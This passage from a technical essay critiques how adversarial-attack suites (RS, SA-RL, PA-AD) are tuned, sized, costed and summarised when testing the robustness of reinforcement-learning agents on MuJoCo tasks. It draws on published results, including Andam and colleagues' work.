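episodes with each strategy, where $\Delta$ is the average drop in return. That is 2 episodes against the undefended agent and 200 against the defended one. In HalfCheetah, an attacker that trains for 2 million steps sees only 2000 episodes in total. A high learning rate, with which the attacker changes its policy a lot after a few episodes, may work well against the first agent. Against the second, it would mostly follow noise.

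The agent also affects how many episodes the attacker trains on. In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls. If the attacker can topple one agent after 100 steps, 2 million steps contain 20,000 episodes. If another agent stays upright for all 1,000 steps, the same number of steps contains only 2,000. The critic's task also changes, because depending on the agent, a fall may come soon after the shift that caused it or much later.

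For these reasons, the best settings could differ between agents. Whether they differ enough to matter depends on how sensitive the learning algorithm is to its settings, and the best evidence on that comes from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### How well settings carry over in ordinary reinforcement learning

SA-RL and PA-AD usually train their attackers with PPO, so the most relevant evidence is about PPO. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) tested PPO on five simulated robots with 625 settings, covering every combination of five values for each of four hyperparameters. They repeated every setting 200 times on each robot to average out luck.

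Three of the four hyperparameters also appear in the attacker grids: the learning rates of the policy and the critic, and the entropy coefficient. The fourth, $\lambda$, controls how PPO estimates whether an action turned out well. PPO relies mostly on the rewards that followed the action when $\lambda$ is close to 1, and mostly on the critic's prediction after one step when it is close to 0.

These are the settings that Adkins and colleagues list for plain PPO on each robot, evidently the best they found:

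| Task | $\lambda$ | Entropy coefficient | Policy's learning rate | Critic's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

No two rows are the same, but four of the five tasks share a learning rate for the policy, and four share one for the critic. This agreement is rough, because neighbouring values in the grid differ by a factor of ten. Someone moving from Ant to HalfCheetah would only have to lower $\lambda$ from 0.7 to 0.5. Yet the Jaccard similarity between the single best settings would be zero for this pair, as for every other, which would imply a complete failure to transfer.

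Adkins and colleagues therefore measure what a shared setting costs. Returns on different robots aren't comparable (PPO's average return during training was about 2300 in HalfCheetah and 33 in Swimmer), so they first put them on a common scale. For a setting $h$ in environment $e$, with average return $\hat{p}(e,h)$, the score is

$$\Gamma(e,h) = \frac{\hat{p}(e,h) - p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e) - p_5(e)}$$

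where $p_5(e)$ and $p_{95}(e)$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the returns observed in that environment. A score of 0 is thus a poor result for that task and a score of 1 a very good one. The sensitivity of the algorithm over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) - \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Gamma(e,h)$$

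The first term is the average score with the best setting for each environment. The second is the average score with the best single setting for all environments. If separate tuning gives 0.95 and the best shared setting gives 0.80, the sensitivity is 0.15. The sensitivity is zero if one setting is best in every environment.

Adkins and colleagues were surprised to find substantial sensitivity by this measure, because the five tasks are fairly similar. They also tested normalisations that are meant to make PPO easier to tune. One of them, common in PPO code, rescales the estimates of how good each action was, so that the size of the updates no longer depends on the size of the rewards. Rescaling would not solve the attacker's problem with defended agents, where every strategy makes only a small difference. It enlarges the noise along with the signal, so the attacker would need just as many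 episodes to tell two strategies apart. This and two similar normalisations improved PPO's best results but also made it more dependent on separate tuning for each task.

The study also found that $\lambda$ was the most valuable hyperparameter of plain PPO to tune separately for each task, if only one could be tuned. Andam and colleagues don't vary $\lambda$ in their grids for SA-RL or PA-AD, so the strongest attacker against some agents may use a value of $\lambda$ that the grids leave out.

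Results for other algorithms mostly point the same way. DQN, an older algorithm, trains a network to estimate the value of each action, much as Robust Sarsa does. According to *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no single learning rate for DQN worked consistently well in even a majority of the environments, each tested with 250 runs per setting. DQN seemed to tolerate a wide range of settings on three common test tasks (Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car), but not when a fourth, Lunar Lander, was added. Likewise, testing attacker settings on only a few similar agents could make the settings seem to transfer well even if they work poorly against other kinds of agent.

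The best attacker settings can also depend on the length of training. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) raises the possibility that researchers tuned one well-known agent too closely to a benchmark of 200 million game frames, and another to a benchmark of 100,000 actions. Attacker settings that work best with 2 million training steps may then be a poor choice for a tester who can run only 200,000.

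*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers algorithms that learn from recorded data, provides some evidence on the other side. In 57 continuous-control environments, one to three hyperparameters accounted for most of an algorithm's sensitivity, but they often differed between datasets. Outside continuous control, the pattern was more stable, and the learning rate was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm. A tester there would at least know to tune the learning rate first, though the same value was not necessarily best everywhere.

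This evidence makes it likely that attacker settings transfer poorly between agents, but it doesn't show how poorly. They may transfer better between agents than PPO's settings do between robots, because two HalfCheetah agents differ only in their policies, while a Hopper and an Ant also differ in their bodies, observations and rewards.

### Luck and near-ties

The lists of best settings for two agents can also have little overlap even when settings transfer perfectly, because one attacker may end up much stronger than another with the same settings but a different seed. If a tester ran the whole grid twice against the same agent, the two lists of the best 22 would therefore differ.

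Suppose the attackers' scores in the two runs follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, which would usually count as good agreement. The two lists of 22 would then share only about 11 members (a Jaccard similarity of 0.33). With a correlation of 0.5, they would share about five (0.14). The same figures would hold for two different agents even if exactly the same settings were best for both. Comparing only the top 5 percent makes luck matter more, because an attacker usually needs both good settings and a good seed to get there.

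The natural control is to attack the same agent twice, using different seeds, and measure how much the best configurations overlap. Andam and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they probably have the data, because they trained three attackers with different seeds for every configuration in their main tests. If attackers with different seeds share 15 of the best 22 configurations on one agent but only two across defences, the settings don't transfer. If they share only three on the same agent, the low overlap across defences is very weak evidence that the settings don't transfer.

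A second control would compare two agents trained with the same defence but different seeds. According to the paper's abstract, the best settings don't transfer across agents, but the experiment compares defences. If settings carried over well between agents that share a defence, a tester could tune the attackers once per defence and reuse the settings for every agent trained with it; otherwise, each agent would need its own search.

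Near-ties are another possible cause. The PA-AD grid combines 36 pairs of learning rates with 12 combinations of the other settings. If only the learning rates mattered, each pair would come in 12 equally good versions, and ten good pairs would make 120 configurations of equal strength. Luck would then decide which 22 of them came out on top. The table below shows the overlap to expect if the same configurations are equally strong against both agents and all the others are weaker:

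| Equally strong configurations | Expected number shared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 120 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 432 | 1 | 0.03 |

In every row, the settings transfer perfectly, since any configuration among the strongest against one agent is also among the strongest against the other. Yet the similarity falls to chance level as the number of equally good configurations grows. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports that PA-AD is less sensitive to its settings than SA-RL. If so, PA-AD should produce more near-ties, and a low overlap may partly mean that the choice of settings matters little.

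In the main results of Andam and colleagues, the Radial agent in HalfCheetah scored 4054 without attack and 4033 under the strongest PA-AD attacker, a drop of 21. Its returns under that attacker had a standard deviation of 536 between episodes, which gives a standard error of roughly 17 over 1000 independent episodes, nearly as large as the whole drop. The ranking of the 432 attackers against this agent is therefore probably mostly noise, and the top 5 percent close to a random draw. If the overlap test used HalfCheetah, all five pairs that include Radial would show an overlap near chance level, whether or not settings transfer. Borrowing attackers for this agent would also do no harm, because almost any of them would give nearly the same return. By contrast, the strongest PA-AD attacker lowered the SA-Reg agent's return from 4903 to 3797, with a standard deviation of only 41, so the ranking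 of attackers against that agent has far less measurement error.

The overlap also doesn't measure how far a configuration falls in the ranking. One that ranks first against one agent and 23rd against another counts as a miss, just like one that falls to last. The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that the best configurations against one algorithm are often "ineffective" against another. That may be true, but checking it requires the returns.

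The best response to the low overlap depends on its cause. If the best settings really differ between agents, the tester needs to try more configurations. If the overlap is low because of luck in training, the tester gains more from training extra seeds of a few good configurations. If the top settings perform almost equally well, the tester can reuse another agent's settings with little risk.

### How much return borrowed settings misjudge

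The subtraction that Adkins and colleagues use for ordinary tuning would also work for attackers, with agents in place of environments. Let $R_i(h)$ be the return of agent $i$ under an attacker with configuration $h$. Since a strong attacker leaves a low return, the maxima become minima and the order of the terms reverses. For $n$ agents, the cost of sharing one configuration is

$$\Phi_{\mathrm{att}} = \min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(h) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_h R_i(h)$$

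If all the agents perform the same task, their returns are already on a common scale, and the result is a number of reward points by which a shared configuration makes the agents look too robust on average. Here is an invented example with two agents:

| Configuration | Return of agent A | Return of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1900 |
| 2 | 1400 | 800 |
| 3 | 1100 | 1000 |

Tuning the attacker separately for each agent gives returns of 1000 for agent A and 800 for agent B, an average of 900. The best shared choice is configuration 3, with an average of 1050, which is 150 points worse for the attacker. But a tester who tuned the attacker only on agent A would use configuration 1 on agent B and measure 1900 instead of 800. Agent B would then seem much more robust than agent A, although it is less robust.

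Suppose configuration 1 had left agent B with 820 instead of 1900. The two agents would still have different best configurations, and the overlap of their top choices would still be zero, so the overlap test can't distinguish this case from the original. But the borrowed configuration would leave agent B only 20 points higher than its own best configuration does, and the ranking would be right.

The example also shows a weakness of the formula for this purpose. It picks the shared configuration with hindsight, after seeing the results for every agent, while a tester with a new agent can only use what worked on earlier ones. A better measure leaves each agent out in turn. Let $h_{-i}$ be the configuration that did the most harm on average to all the agents except $i$. The error from borrowing it is

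$$\Delta_i = R_i(h_{-i}) - \min_h R_i(h)$$

With six defences, this gives six numbers, so one can see whether borrowing settings misjudges all the defences a little or one of them badly. In the camera-image experiments of Huang and colleagues, SA-RL and PA-AD ran with borrowed settings and did poorly. Such a measure could also show how much of that poor performance came from the settings, which the experiments left open.

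Luck affects this calculation too, because the strongest of 432 attackers is strong partly by luck. Suppose all configurations are equally good against six agents, and the returns under attack vary only by luck, with a standard deviation of 100 points. The lowest return on each agent would still be about 300 points below the average. Averaging over the six agents cancels some of the luck, so the best shared configuration would be only about 120 points below. $\Phi_{\mathrm{att}}$ would then be about 180, even though no setting is better than any other. Choosing the configurations with one seed and measuring their returns with another avoids this problem. A lucky attacker still counts for the agent's robustness score, because the harm it does is real, but its luck doesn't carry over to a new attacker trained with the same settings.

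Low overlap between two agents' best configurations is most dangerous for tests that reuse only one or two attackers, because a single borrowed configuration may be a bad choice for the new agent. A tester who borrows all 22 of another agent's best configurations needs only one of them to be strong. Even 22 random configurations have about a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the new agent's best 22.

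### Learning rates scaled to each agent

Earlier researchers already adapted some attacker settings to the agent. The rule that Zhang and colleagues used for SA-RL in 2021, 0.3 to 3 times the learning rates of the training-time attacker or else of the agent itself, gives very different ranges:

| Agent | Range for the attacker's policy | Range for the attacker's critic |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.00009 to 0.0009 | 0.00003 to 0.0003 |
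| HalfCheetah, SA-ATLA | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.00009 to 0.0009 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-ATLA with memory | 0.0009 to 0.009 | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Ant, PPO | 0.000015 to 0.00015 | 0.000003 to 0.00003 |
| Walker2d, SA-ATLA with memory | 0.00009 to 0.0009 | 0.009 to 0.09 |

The first and third agents perform the same task, but their search ranges meet only at the end points. The strongest attackers this search could find against them would therefore have almost no settings in common. Because this follows from the design of the search, it isn't evidence that the best settings differ. For Robust Sarsa, Zhang and colleagues used the same 30 settings against every agent.

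Tying the attacker's learning rates to those used in training makes some sense, because the attacker acts in the same simulator and its rewards are on the same scale. But the hyperparameters listed in the 2021 paper suggest that a range of 0.3 to 3 times the agent's rates is too narrow for agents trained without an attacker. For the 12 SA-ATLA variants, Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rates of the training-time attacker separately from those of the agent. The attacker's policy ended up with between 0.2 and 10 times the agent's rate, and its critic with between 0.1 and 33 times. In six of the 12 cases, at least one of the two rates was clearly outside the range that the tests would have searched. The comparison isn't exact, since Zhang and colleagues chose these attackers to train robust agents, not to do the most harm to a finished one.

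Andam and colleagues instead use the same grid for every agent, so an agent's training can't lead the search to the wrong settings. But a fixed grid can miss good settings too. Their learning rates for SA-RL run from 0.0001 to 0.005, while the 2021 search for the Ant agent in the table used critic learning rates of at most 0.00003. They didn't test Ant, but their grid would have included none of those values.

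## How many attackers are needed, and of how many kinds?

A tester who can't rely on settings borrowed from another agent has to train many attackers against each new agent. These can come from one family, with different settings, or from several families. The published results support using several, because each of the three learned attacks (RS, SA-RL and PA-AD) beat the other two by more than 1000 points on at least one agent. Within a family, a few dozen random configurations will probably include a strong one, but they can miss a rare configuration that does far more harm than the rest.

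### No family is always the strongest

Andam and colleagues report the lowest return that each attack family reached against each of 18 agents, one for each combination of six defences and three tasks. RS was the strongest family against 10 agents, SA-RL against 7 and PA-AD against 1, although PA-AD supplied 1296 of the 2328 attackers and RS only 432.

The choice of families can decide which agent looks more robust. These are the returns of two agents on Walker2d:

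| Agent | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5781 | 1624 | 4701 | 3737 | 1624 |
| Advis | 4627 | 3190 | 2155 | 3620 | 2155 |

SA-RL and PA-AD both rank the PA-ATLA agent first. A tester who ran only these two attack families would have trained 1896 attackers against each agent and reported scores of 3737 for PA-ATLA and 2155 for Advis. Adding RS lowers PA-ATLA's score to 1624, which puts it below Advis.

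The returns vary a lot between episodes, which weakens the example, but episode noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap of 531 between the two lowest returns. The standard deviation was 1286 for PA-ATLA under RS and 1463 for Advis under SA-RL. Over 1000 independent episodes, these deviations would give the difference between two ordinary means a standard error of about 62. Andam and colleagues report interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the episodes. Their error can be about twice as large if a robot either falls early or finishes the episode, but the gap would still be about four standard errors wide. The gap of 117 under PA-AD could easily be chance.

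A bigger weakness is that the table includes only one agent per defence. Another training run with the same settings might produce an agent with quite different vulnerabilities, so the table is better evidence about these two agents than about the two defences.

The ranking of two agents also reverses in Hopper, the second such case. Under SA-RL, the SA-ATLA agent kept a reward of 1452 and the SA-Reg agent 1128. RS lowered the SA-ATLA agent's reward to 869, with a standard deviation of only 52, while no attack family brought the SA-Reg agent below 1128. Testing with SA-RL alone would therefore have made the less robust agent look like the more robust one.

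The Walker2d result also shows that a large search within one family can fail badly. An SA-RL attacker may output any permitted observation, so in principle it could copy the best of the 432 RS attackers, which reduced the PA-ATLA agent's score to 1624. Yet none of the 600 SA-RL attackers got the score below 4701. Training more of them might eventually have helped, but the RS attackers did better with fewer attempts and less compute per attacker.

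### What a missing family costs

In their companion paper, Andam and colleagues ran the same three attack families against 15 more agents. Some combine SA-Reg with Radial or WocaR-RL. Others use new methods called RaC, which limit the harm an attack may do and adjust the weight of the robustness term during training to stay within that limit. Together, the two papers cover 33 agents.

The table below shows the error a tester would have made by using fewer attack families. The error is how far the lowest return found with those families is above the lowest return found with all three.

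| Family | Strongest against | Errors over 200 if used alone | Largest error if used alone | Errors over 200 if left out | Largest error if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 17 agents | 10 agents | 1064 | 2 agents | 2113 |
| SA-RL | 12 agents | 5 agents | 3077 | 3 agents | 1034 |
| PA-AD | 4 agents | 8 agents | 2113 | 2 agents | 1064 |

For most agents, two families would have been enough. Leaving out one family changes the result by more than 200 points for only seven of the 33 agents, but for three of those seven the error exceeds 1000 points, each time from leaving out a different family. How often a family ranks first is therefore a poor way to judge whether a tester can leave it out.

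PA-AD is the best example of this. On the first 18 agents, leaving it out would have changed only one result, by 8 points, so a tester might reasonably have dropped it to save computation. But a Walker2d agent trained with RaC-Mono, one of the new methods, scored 2667 under RS, 3108 under SA-RL and only 1603 under PA-AD.

Six of the seven large errors occur on Walker2d, one on HalfCheetah and none on Hopper. Someone who tested a reduced suite only on Hopper would have concluded that any two families suffice.

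Some of the additional experiments in both papers use only RS, which makes their results less reliable. When Andam and colleagues vary the attack budget, they report that the Advis agent on Walker2d keeps a return of 3190 at a budget of 0.05, but SA-RL lowers it to 2155 at the same budget. The companion paper also uses RS to compare RaC-Radial agents with different tolerances, where the tolerance is the share of its return that an agent may lose under attack. On HalfCheetah, the agent with a tolerance of 20 percent kept 4681 under RS, and the one with 50 percent kept 3769. SA-RL lowered the first agent to 3728, so we can't tell which agent is more robust without running SA-RL against the second one too.

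### New attacks have lowered old scores

The scores of the older defences fell each time researchers invented a stronger attack. The table follows four agents trained with SA-Reg. Its third column gives the lowest return under five attacks that predate SA-RL: random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Snooping and RS. The results for SA-RL come from Zhang and colleagues in 2021, and those for PA-AD from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*

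| Task | No attack | Five older attacks | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3705 | 1130 | 1076 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 4487 | 3668 | 2908 | 1042 |
| HalfCheetah | 3632 | 3283 | 3028 | 2512 |
| Ant | 4292 | 3412 | 2511 | −1296 |

The Walker2d agent loses at least three quarters of its return in the worst case, but the older attacks reduced it by less than a fifth. The return measured under those attacks was a correct but very loose upper bound on the agent's worst-case return.

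The new attacks also changed the measured gap between defences. In 2021, the best defence on HalfCheetah combined SA-ATLA, SA-Reg and a network with memory. Its agent had a return of 4806 under the strongest attack of the time, 1778 more than the SA-Reg agent. PA-AD lowered the two agents' returns to 2576 and 2512. This difference of 64 is well within the error of a 50-episode test, since the first agent's return had a standard deviation of 1548.

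Comparisons by the inventors of an attack tend to favour it. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* found PA-AD strongest against 14 of 16 agents in MuJoCo. The exceptions were an undefended HalfCheetah agent and a PA-ATLA agent on Hopper. In the two 2026 papers, PA-AD was strongest against only 4 of 33 agents. For the agents from 2021, the older paper's RS and SA-RL scores are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published, so the paper apparently used a new search for PA-AD but not for RS or SA-RL. Andam and colleagues also gave RS 144 settings, up from 30. But the agents differ too, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from tuning.

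The formula in the appendix of the Advis paper omits the target action, but this is very likely a misprint rather than a fault in the code that could explain PA-AD's weak results in 2026. If the code had used that formula, all 432 configurations would have had practically the same effect on an agent. Andam and colleagues plot the returns of five agents under each configuration, and some agents do well against most configurations but fail badly against a few.

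Scores can also differ between papers because the defences differ. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL and reported that it kept 20 percent more return than PA-ATLA on Walker under the strongest attack. In the tests of Andam and colleagues, the WocaR-RL agent on Walker2d kept a return of 185, while the PA-ATLA agent kept 1624. The larger attack suite may not explain this reversal, because Andam and colleagues had removed the SA-Reg penalty from all other defences to test each idea by itself, and the original WocaR-RL includes a weighted form of that penalty. With SA-Reg added back, WocaR-RL kept 4444 in the companion paper.

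Even among simple attacks that need no training, the strongest one varies between Atari games. Two such attacks are MinBest, which makes the agent's preferred action as unlikely as possible, and MinQ, which steers the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested both against agents trained with DQN. In Boxing, MinBest lowered the score from 96 to 53, while MinQ lowered it only to 88. In RoadRunner, MinQ lowered the score from 46,278 to 5765, while MinBest lowered it only to 17,012.

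Simple attacks are worth including in a suite because they need little computation beyond the episodes used to measure them. In the 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a simpler attack (the critic attack, MAD or Snooping) did more harm than the best of 30 RS attackers against 5 of 28 agents, though RS or SA-RL produced the lowest return for each agent. On the camera images described earlier, MAD did more harm than SA-RL and PA-AD. The suite of Andam and colleagues contains only learned attackers, so a simple attack might produce a lower return than any of them on some agent.

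Adding more attackers from the existing families cannot show what a new family would do, so it makes sense to add one that learns in a different way. SA-RL and PA-AD both learn by trial and error with PPO, and both did poorly against the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d. RS, which learns a critic from recorded runs, succeeded against the same agent. One candidate would be a version of RS whose critic estimates returns as if the attack continues after the current step. This would remove RS's short-sightedness without requiring trial and error. Liang and colleagues already train such a critic, but to make agents robust rather than to attack them.

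### How large the suites are

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested each agent with 30 RS attackers and 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers, in addition to the four simpler attacks. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* searched 216 configurations of PA-AD on Walker. Andam and colleagues trained 2328 attackers against each agent.

The last figure overstates the difference somewhat, because it counts each of the 776 configurations three times, once for each random seed. The abstract of the Advis paper claims 6 to 14 times more configurations than earlier work. Those factors match the ratios of 1296 to 216 PA-AD attackers and 432 to 30 RS attackers, so they seem to include the seeds. Without the seeds, the PA-AD search is twice as large as the earlier one and the RS search about five times as large. The companion paper describes all 2328 attackers as different configurations, but its totals for the three families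 are exactly three times the grid sizes.

Extra seeds show whether a configuration is reliably strong. But a tester who only wants to find the lowest return should usually try three different configurations rather than three seeds of one, because attackers with the same settings tend to be similarly strong and repeating them explores less.

### What a random sample finds

Suppose a fraction $q$ of all configurations in a family is strong enough to reveal an agent's weakness. The probability that $m$ random configurations include at least one of them is

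$$P = 1 - (1-q)^m$$

For the top 5 percent, $q$ is 0.05 and the formula becomes $1 - 0.95^m$. The table also gives the probabilities for rarer configurations:

| Random configurations | Top 5 percent | Top 1 percent | Top 0.2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 7% | 1% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% | 3% |
| 28 | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 6% |
| 56 | 94% | 43% | 11% |
| 200 | >99% | 87% | 33% |
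| 776 | >99% | >99% | 79% |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters, so 59 random configurations have a 95 percent chance of including one from the top 5 percent however many there are. A grid, by comparison, grows several times larger with each added hyperparameter. The calculation also doesn't require good settings to transfer between agents, because the tester draws and trains new attackers for each agent. The overlap test described earlier is an argument against reusing a few configurations from other agents, but it doesn't by itself show that every agent needs hundreds.

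Whether the top 5 percent is good enough depends on how the attackers' strength is distributed. If the returns under attack follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 points, the lowest of 30 returns lies about 204 points below the average, and the lowest of 2328 about 347 points. Training 78 times as many attackers then lowers the reported return by only about 140 points. But if an agent keeps a return of 4000 against almost every attacker and 2 of 776 configurations lower it to 500, a sample of 30 has a 92 percent chance of missing both, and the tester would then report about 4000. The agents in the plot by Andam and colleagues that do well against most PA-AD attackers but fail against a few resemble the second case.

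Andam and colleagues compared random search with their full grid for one attacker family (RS) and one defence (PA-ATLA). They tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 random configurations, drawn from the same ranges as the grid. The learning rate, for example, was sampled log-uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.005. None of the random searches produced a stronger attacker than the grid's best, but the larger ones came closer to it.

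This result is weak evidence about which method is more efficient, because the grid had more attempts. It covered 144 configurations, while the four random trials produced 105 attackers if they drew separate configurations. Even if the methods were equally efficient, so that each attacker was equally likely to be the strongest, the grid would have a 58 percent chance (144/249) of containing the strongest one, or 80 percent if its results include all three seeds. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attackers and repeat the random draw many times.

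The experiment fits the formula in one respect, since a sample of 56 attackers should come close to the best ones and a sample of 7 often should not. The curves appear only in a figure, without numerical values, so it is hard to tell how many points a tester would lose by stopping at 56. The answer might also differ for SA-RL and PA-AD, which train two networks and have more hyperparameters.

Andam and colleagues prefer the grid because it is thorough and doesn't add more randomness to the test. The second reason is weaker, since a tester can draw the random configurations once, publish the list and use it for every agent. Random search also tries more values of each hyperparameter. The grid's 144 RS configurations contain only six learning rates, each used 24 times, while 56 random configurations contain 56 different ones. If the best learning rate for an agent lies between two grid values,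 the grid won't test it. If the Polyak rate hardly matters for that agent, most of the grid's runs repeat nearly the same attack.

For routine comparisons between agents, a full grid therefore seems unnecessary. But no fixed number of attackers guarantees that the suite includes the strongest one. If all random attackers are equally likely to be the strongest, doubling a suite has a 50 percent chance of producing a new lowest return, whether the suite has 30 attackers or 3000. The size of the drop should shrink as the suite grows, which a tester can check by adding attackers in batches and recording how far each batch lowers the result. If the last doubling lowered it by 20 points, the next is unlikely to matter much, although the suite may still be missing a rare and very harmful configuration.

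Existing data could answer much of this. Andam and colleagues' test software saves the return of every episode, so they could draw random subsets from their 2328 attackers and plot the lowest return against subset size. Doing this for each of the 33 agents would show for which agents 30 or 200 attackers would have been enough.

### What a full suite costs

In the companion paper, Andam and colleagues give the computing time for testing one agent on one task:

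| Family | Attackers | CPU-hours | Minutes per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 432 | 172 | 24 |
| SA-RL | 600 | 275 | 28 |
| PA-AD | 1296 | 935 | 43 |
| Total | 2328 | 1382 | 36 |

A single processor core would need 58 days to run the whole suite, but the attackers train independently, so 64 cores could finish it in less than a day. Testing the six defences takes 8292 CPU-hours per task, or about 25,000 for all three tasks. Testing the eight methods in the companion paper takes about 33,000. A university group with access to a computing cluster can run tests on this scale occasionally but may not want to repeat them for every version of an agent.

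PA-AD uses two thirds of the time, partly because its grid is the largest and partly because each attacker takes longer. An SA-RL attacker trains for the same 2 million steps in about a third less time, probably because PA-AD has to calculate a gradient at every step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, by contrast, reported that PA-AD takes less running time than SA-RL. Both results can be true if PA-AD needs fewer steps to become strong, in which case 2 million may be more than it needs.

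A much smaller suite can still cover all three families. Running 60 random configurations from each, with one seed per configuration, would take about 95 CPU-hours, or 7 percent of the full suite's CPU time. Each family's sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of that family's top 5 percent of configurations, and the chance that all three do is about 87 percent. This seems better than running 240 RS attackers, which would take about as long and would miss any weakness that only SA-RL or PA-AD can find.

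A tester can also save time when measuring the attackers. Andam and colleagues run each one for 1000 episodes, which can take up to a million steps, half as many as training an SA-RL or PA-AD attacker. Most attackers are too weak to affect the result, and 50 episodes are enough to rule them out. If the standard deviation is 1000 points, the standard error is about 141 after 50 episodes and about 32 after 1000. The tester could run every attacker for 50 episodes and then run the strongest 20 for 1000 new ones, which would also correct for attackers that looked strong in the first round only by luck.

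The total of 1382 CPU-hours covers only the agents that appear in the results. Each defence has its own settings, so the researchers first had to choose among many trained agents. For the Advis paper, they discarded agents that did poorly without attack, tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen learned attackers, and ran the full suite on those that passed. For the companion paper, they used 40 RS attackers in the middle step. A small suite works well for this selection because an agent that fails against even one of 20 attackers has a real weakness, and an agent that passes by luck is still tested against the full suite.

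Choosing the final agent is riskier. In both papers, Andam and colleagues kept the agent that did best under the full suite and reported its returns under that same suite. This favours robust agents, but also agents against which these particular attackers happened to train badly. The reported returns are still upper bounds on the worst-case return, up to measurement error, but a second set of attackers might lower them more than it would lower the returns of an agent picked in advance. Training a few dozen new attackers against the chosen agent, with new settings and seeds, would show how large this effect is and add only a few percent to the total compute.

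Using early results to guide the search may save more time. Andam and colleagues plan to add automatic tuning of learned attackers to their software. Such a method could first test random configurations from every family, then spend the remaining time on ones similar to those that harm the agent most. Unlike a fixed grid, it would adapt to each agent. But it could settle too early on one family, so part of the time should go to the other families until the end.

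## Which number should be reported, and what claim does it support?

A test with 2328 attackers produces 2328 returns for each agent, and the way a tester summarises them can decide which agent looks more robust. Suppose agent A keeps a return of 4000 under nine attackers and 100 under the tenth, while agent B keeps 3000 under all ten:

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3610 | 3000 |
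| Median | 4000 | 3000 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 2050 | 3000 |
| Minimum | 100 | 3000 |

By the mean and the median, agent A looks better. By the minimum and CVaR, agent B does. CVaR, short for conditional value-at-risk, is a measure from finance. Here it is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. If $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$ are the returns under $n$ attackers, sorted from the lowest, and $k = \alpha n$ is a whole number, then

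$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{(i)}$$

With ten attackers, CVaR equals the minimum at $\alpha = 0.1$ and the mean at $\alpha = 1$. Agent A's CVaR is 2700 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 3025 at $\alpha = 0.4$, and it rises above agent B's between those two values of $\alpha$. The median is the least suitable of the four summaries, because agent A's median would still be 4000 if four of the ten attackers left the agent with 100.

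### Real agents whose ranking changes

Andam and colleagues sorted the returns of five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers. They judge one agent the most robust because no attacker made it fail catastrophically, but another agent had the highest mean and median return even though a few attackers made it fail. They therefore recommend the minimum and CVaR. Five agents are enough to show that the mean and median can favor a less robust agent, but too few to show how often this happens.

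The choice of $\alpha$ can matter too. In an additional experiment, Andam and colleagues used A3C, another reinforcement learning algorithm, in place of PPO and attacked the resulting agents with RS. These are the results in Hopper:

| Defence | Minimum | CVaR at 0.01 | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 992 | 995 | 999 |
| Radial | 955 | 980 | 1016 |
| Advis | 996 | 1008 | 1022 |

SA-Reg is ahead of Radial in the first two columns and behind it in the third. Advis leads in all three, but its 4-point lead over SA-Reg in the minimum is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which would be about 5 points with 1000 episodes per attacker.

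For the main experiments, Andam and colleagues plotted CVaR for values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis was ahead of the other five defences over the whole range. On Walker2d, Advis was ahead of SA-Reg up to about $\alpha = 0.02$, and SA-Reg was ahead above that.

If these curves pool all 2328 attackers, $\alpha = 0.02$ covers the worst 47. No attacker lowered the Advis agent's return below 2155, so its CVaR is at least 2155 at every $\alpha$. Just beyond the crossing, the SA-Reg agent's CVaR is higher than the Advis agent's, so fewer than about 50 attackers can leave the SA-Reg agent with a return below 2155. The strongest of them leaves it with 401.

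Andam and colleagues suggest a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one elsewhere. But $\alpha$ isn't the probability of a failure in use, because real attackers don't pick their settings at random from the tester's grid and then accept whatever they get. An opponent who can train the whole suite will use the strongest attacker, so the minimum is the relevant figure. An opponent with less computing power might train $m$ attackers and use the best one. If they choose the $m$ attackers at random from the suite, the agent's expected return is

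$$E_m = \sum_{i=1}^{n-m+1} r_{(i)}\, \frac{\binom{n-i}{m-1}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

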